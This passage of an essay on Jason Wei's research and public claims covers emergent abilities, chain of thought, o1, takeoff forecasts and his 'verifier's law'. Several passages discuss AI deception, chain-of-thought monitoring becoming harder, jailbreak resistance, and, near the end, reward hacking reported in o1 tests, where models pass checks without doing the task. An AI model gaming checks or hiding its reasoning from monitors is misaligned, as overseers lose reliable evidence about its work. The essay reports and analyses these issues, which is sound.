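Some of the excitement started with the team. In one version of their abstract, Wei and colleagues wrote that emergence "implies that additional scaling could further expand" the range of abilities. In the journal version, they wrote only that it "raises the question" of whether scaling could do so. The stronger wording was still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face well after the journal printed the milder one. In their Stanford HAI post, Wei and Bommasani also invited the research community to examine "the mysteries of emergence".

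However, the team had warned in the survey that all-or-nothing scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", so critics who blame the survey for hiding this possibility are wrong. A fairer complaint is that people repeated the definition without the caveat, and that Wei did little to draw attention to the caveat when he promoted the idea.

### Scepticism as reassurance

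People who wanted to play down AI risk also overstated the evidence. CSET reports that the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives described the emergent abilities survey as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The committee was referring to the mirage paper, in which Schaeffer and his co-authors had claimed much less.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, drew a broader conclusion from the same paper in a 2024 newsletter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He described a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter, giggling loudly, recruited her little brother to mislead him. He reasoned that AI would learn to deceive gradually, as children do. If models ever learned to deceive people deliberately, he was sure developers would notice early and have "plenty of time" to step in.

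Ng illustrated the mirage argument with a ten-digit combination lock, where progress on each digit is gradual but the lock opens only if all ten are right. The example works, but it doesn't support his reassurance. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of opening the lock rises from 11% to 60%. For anyone worried about what is behind the lock, the chance of opening it is what matters, and the gradual progress on each digit is useful only if somebody is already measuring it.

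For many dangerous abilities, nobody knows what to measure. CSET gave the example of an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Teams with and without a model spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans, and the models didn't seem to help. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run the trials. Some smooth measure may exist that would show in advance when a future model will start to help, but CSET doubted it would be easy to find.

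Progress that is gradual across model sizes can still be abrupt for users, and often for governments, because developers don't release every size in between. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only months apart, but the UK government noted that on calculus questions GPT-3.5 did worse than most people while GPT-4 scored around the human median. Ng himself gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wrote that its victory surprised the public even though it followed years of gradual improvement.

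An ability that grows slowly can still become dangerous. Ng's confidence depended on developers continuing to monitor their systems and test them with simulated attacks, and gradual progress would help if they did. But experiments on scoring methods cannot show whether companies and governments will test well enough and act on the results.

The University of Bath went further than Ng in an August 2024 press release about the experiments in which Lu's team had traced emergent abilities to in-context learning. The university said that AI posed no existential threat to humanity and that language models were inherently controllable, predictable and safe. In the same release, Iryna Gurevych, who had led the research with a colleague at Bath, cautioned that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

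The experiments showed that particular models did poorly on particular tasks without examples, which doesn't support the university's headline. A person who wants to misuse a model can supply the examples, and a developer can train the next model differently. Lu's result does weaken the case for one scenario, in which a model acquires complex reasoning that nobody asked for merely because it got bigger. Most of the case for caution, including all of Anderljung's regulatory proposals, doesn't depend on that scenario.

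### Chain of thought as a safety term

"Chain of thought" caused much less argument than "emergent", but its role in safety debates changed more. At first, people cited it as a warning about testing. The UK government gave it as an example of an improvement that people can make to a model with few resources after its developer has trained it. CSET made the same point and added that a test that ignores such methods will probably understate what a model can do. Both described the instruction to think "step by step", which comes from Kojima and colleagues, rather than the worked examples Wei's team had used. By then the name covered any method of getting a model to write out its reasoning.

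Safety researchers have since begun to study that reasoning directly. OpenAI and its competitors started training models to reason at length before answering, which gave the researchers a lot of text to read. Wei is one of many co-authors of *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes how an OpenAI team trained models to recall the company's written safety rules and reason about them before replying to a user. In 2025 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* called on developers to preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Tomek Korbak wrote it with a large group of co-authors from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers and governments now treat such reasoning as evidence about why a model acted as it did and what it might do next.

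This requires far more of a chain of thought than Wei and his co-authors did in 2022. They wanted higher scores on maths problems, and for that purpose the written steps did not have to match what was happening inside the network. For someone checking whether a model is cheating or planning to deceive its users, that match matters most. Korbak and his co-authors had already called the opportunity "fragile" in their subtitle, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

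## 2023 to 2026: Wei's public claims about the pace of progress

Wei joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped build o1, a model trained to write a chain of thought without the user asking for one. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI lists Wei among 21 "foundational contributors" to the research, along with Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, whose GSM8K record Wei's team at Google had narrowly beaten in 2022.

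### o1

Chain-of-thought prompting did not change the model's parameters, but for o1 OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

On AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest maths students in American high schools, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, had averaged 12%. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring function chose from 1,000. GSM8K, the main test in the 2022 paper, had become too easy to separate the best models.

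OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used in training and in answering, and accuracy rose smoothly in both graphs, with compute on a logarithmic scale. AIME answers are either right or wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't produce a sudden jump here. But the graphs cover only one model, so they can't show how abruptly the ability first appears as models get bigger.

Wei was fairly restrained on the day o1 launched. In a post quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), he said that strong exam results did not necessarily mean "something that a user can feel". Even as a scientist, he found it hard to think of prompts that GPT-4o failed, o1 handled well and he could grade, but when he did find one, o1 felt "totally magical".

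Wei was more excited about o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day. Willison (2024) quotes him calling it "the most surprising research result I've seen in the past year" because it scored over 60% on AIME, while OpenAI reported 44.6% for o1-preview. Wei was best known for showing what only large models could do, but a better training method had now given a small model a difficult skill. He had allowed for this in his 2022 survey, which noted that the scale needed for an ability could change.

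### Against a fast takeoff

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Fortune (2025) defined "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and placed Altman among those who expect a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff. Some readers still accused him of hype.

Wei made a similar argument in a thread on X in the middle of that year. He argued that there would be no fast takeoff, and that self-improvement would be "extremely gradual" and take "probably a decade".

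He had three reasons. First, a model's ability to train itself is not all-or-nothing, so models should do it badly at first and then improve. Second, some domains are much harder to improve in than others. His example was Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada with very few speakers. A model can practise maths against an answer key, but it can't learn much more Tlingit until somebody collects more examples of the language. Third, an AI that does research still has to wait for experiments to run, however clever it is.

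The last of these is probably the strongest. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. This limit is less strict than it seems, though, because a better researcher might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once on the same computers.

Wei's Tlingit example does not contradict the 2022 survey. If abilities appear at different times, each can arrive suddenly while the overall trend stays smooth. His claim that self-training is not all-or-nothing is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. Training a new model takes many steps, and he and his co-authors had reported some of their sharpest jumps on multi-step tasks.

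The problem is worse under the formula from the mirage argument. If a project needs 100 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of projects. At 99% it will finish 37%. Wei's best defence is that research isn't like this, because researchers notice mistakes and go back, and a badly trained model is still worth something. That is a good defence, but it relies on the same argument about partial credit that his critics made and he answered in 2023.

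Smooth progress so far also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because most people who expect one think it will begin once AI can do AI research well.

### Verifier's law

The thread explained why progress would be uneven, and in July 2025 Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offered a rule for where it would be fastest. He began by observing that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

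Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. If a program can score answers, a developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that work. The faster and more reliable the scoring, the more the model learns from the same effort.

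Wei listed five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

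Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing many solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Wei predicted that any solvable problem that meets the five conditions "will be solved in the next few years".

People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for competition maths or a good set of tests for code. This may be the most useful part of the essay, because developers can use it to decide what to build.

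Wei's verifier's law is much weaker as a law than a scaling law, which has a fitted curve behind it. Wei gave no unit for verifiability and no measurements of how fast AI learns more or less verifiable tasks. He also wrote that the ability to train AI is proportional to "whether" a task has the five properties, which can't be literally true because "whether" isn't an amount.

Wei's main evidence was that AI had solved most of the benchmarks researchers had proposed. But he also pointed out that benchmarks are less likely to become popular if they are hard to check. If nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, there are few others to compare them with, so their history can't show that AI learns easily checked tasks faster than other tasks.

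The law is also limited to problems that are "possible to solve," so if AI fails at an easily checked one, a defender can always say that the problem wasn't solvable. The version with a deadline is better, at least for problems that people have already solved or that experts have independent reason to think solvable.

Alperen Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends at the end of the essay, tested the general idea on prime factorisation. Multiplying a few primes together quickly shows whether they are the factors of a number, but finding the factors of a very large number is so hard that widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. Keles exaggerated by comparing the known methods to brute force, which is much slower. Still, no published method makes it practical to factor the largest numbers used in encryption on an ordinary computer.

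Keles objected that a wrong answer gives no clue about how wrong it is. A chess player can learn from comparing two losing games, but someone who compares two failed attempts at factoring a number learns almost nothing. Keles therefore proposed replacing verifiability with "verifiable progress".

Factorisation is a counterexample to the short form of verifier's law, unless "possible to solve" excludes it. It isn't a counterexample to the five-condition form, because it doesn't meet the condition on continuous reward. The table shows how Wei's definitions apply to his own examples and to Keles's.

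| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing hexagons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solving a Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Factoring a large number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding the best diet | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

Wei acknowledged that most benchmarks fail the last condition too, but said that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples gives a continuous reward. That works only if the model gets some of them right, because otherwise the average is zero and there is nothing to reward. Researchers trying to forecast emergent abilities had the same problem when small models all scored zero.

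Checks can also miss important problems. One of Wei's examples was Instagram, which took many engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But a layperson can't see whether it is leaking passwords. A particular security flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but it is much harder to establish that there are none. Keles made a related point about software tests. Two people testing the same system would write different tests, because tests depend on what their author thinks the program should do.

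### The Stanford talk

By late October 2025 Wei, then at Meta, had combined these ideas in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. Kim (2025) reposted the club's description of the talk in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. It called Wei "one of the inventors of Chain of Thought reasoning", which is more credit than he claims himself.

According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, an online summary, Wei's first idea was that intelligence is becoming a commodity. Once AI can do something, the cost of doing it falls quickly, partly because models like o1 can use more computing on hard questions and less on easy ones. The second was verifier's law. The third was that AI has a "jagged edge", meaning that each task improves at its own rate and there is no single moment of takeoff. He expected faster progress on digital tasks than on physical ones, and on tasks with plenty of data. A task with little data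 could be an exception if it had one clear measure of success, since a model could generate its own data by practising.

*AI in 2025*, another summary of the talk, includes a forecast that AI research could be automated by 2027. It also reports Wei saying that plumbing and hairdressing would stay very hard for AI, and joking that planning a date night that satisfied his girlfriend was impossible. The forecast is second-hand, and the first summary doesn't include it. If he did say it, it seems hard to reconcile with "probably a decade" of extremely gradual self-improvement. Both could still be true if automated researchers spent years waiting for experiments, which is roughly what he had argued in the thread.

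Both summaries also give a rule of thumb that tasks people find easy tend to be easier for AI. This looks like the weakest part of the talk. Wei himself mentioned that ChatGPT's answer had long been that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, a mistake few adults would make, and many more people can fix a tap than can do research mathematics.

### The claims against the evidence of 2026

The best evidence for verifier's law came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's article "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified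 it as correct the next day, as they recorded in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

The problem is a striking example of a task that is extremely hard to do but easy to check. Checking took a day, longer than the few seconds Wei described, but mathematicians had been working on the problem for 167 years. His essay was 16 months old at the time.

But the result goes beyond what the five conditions predicted. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, giving little idea of how close a failed attempt came. Breaking the problem into smaller results that Lean can check separately would provide some of the missing feedback. People also played a part. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". And nobody could have been sure beforehand that the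 hypothesis was "possible to solve".

On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

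Growth of this kind is gradual, in that there is no single leap, but it is fast. At that rate, models that can do an hour's work will be followed two years later by models that can do about 100 hours' work. For anyone trying to prepare, the difference between this and a sudden jump may not matter much. Wei used "extremely gradual" to describe self-improvement rather than ability in general, so METR's trend doesn't refute him, but it does make the phrase sound complacent.

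METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. That is consistent with verifier's law if performance on such tasks improves more slowly, but Wei never said how much more slowly. Wei's position gets more support from "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published on 10 November by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Bommasani co-wrote the emergence survey with Wei. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because performance can improve on both kinds of task while the gap widens.

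The three also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Wei was explaining why AI itself would take time to improve, whereas their argument would apply even if AI improved quickly.

The evidence on self-improvement is mixed, and some of it comes from a single company. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. This fits Wei's view well, since AI was doing much of the work but hadn't removed the other bottlenecks.

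In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported it in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases". His statement and the October one could both be true, because AI could be an important source of progress without yet raising the overall rate. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with figures. Still, if Kavukcuoglu is right, self-improvement had begun to matter within 18 months of Wei's thread, and the argument is now about how fast it will go.

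Wei's conclusion still has defenders. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff, even though coding assistants are "abruptly transforming" engineering and research jobs. Wei's forecast covers a decade, most of which is left. So far he has been more accurate about where progress would be fastest than about its speed.

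### From Meta to Mercor

Wei moved from OpenAI to Meta's new superintelligence lab in July 2025. On 18 November 2026 Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, announced that Wei was joining the company as chief scientist. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 called him "the father of chain of thought" in the headline of its report on the move, *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Wei said that as more companies train AI models, data will shape the next frontier.

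Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment business and now supplies AI developers with experts, training data and evaluations. If a lab wants its model to be better at financial analysis, Mercor finds people in finance who can write realistic tasks and grade the answers. Its network has more than five million people. According to the Hong Kong report *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor*, from 信報, investors had just valued the company at $20 billion, up from about $10 billion in the previous round.

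The job follows naturally from verifier's law. At OpenAI, Wei had worked on several tests that make answers easier to check, including SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with definite answers, and HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. Mercor is trying to do the same for law, banking and consulting. 机器之心 reports that in one experiment, Mercor's researchers trained an open model further and raised its score on the company's own test of professional work from 16% to 27%.

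It also means that Wei now works for a company that profits if people believe him about data. Similarly, OpenAI was selling access to o1 when he called it magical, and a lab that wants to avoid heavy regulation has reason to like a prediction of gradual progress. These incentives don't make his claims wrong. Foody said that Wei had been a Mercor customer for several years, so he may have joined a company whose product he already valued. Wei also told users that they might not notice o1's improvements, which was unlikely to help OpenAI sell it.

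Apart from the 2022 survey's short section on risks and his part in *Deliberative Alignment*, Wei has said little in public about safety and almost nothing about regulation. His posts on the day OpenAI launched o1 were about maths and science. The company did make claims about safety, reporting that o1-preview scored 84% on one test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's rules, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons and partly so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable. Willison, who builds software with these models, called that decision "a big step backwards" for transparency.

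His silence is a pity, because verifier's law clearly bears on safety. It implies that AI will improve fastest at whatever developers can score, and many of the qualities they most want in a safe model, such as honesty when nobody is checking, are hard to score. A model rewarded for passing a check may also learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reported "interesting instances" of this in its tests of o1. Wei's low-noise condition is relevant here, since it requires the result of a check to reflect the real quality of a solution. But he treated the reliability of a check as a fixed property of the task, and a sufficiently capable model can find faults in a check that looked reliable with weaker models.
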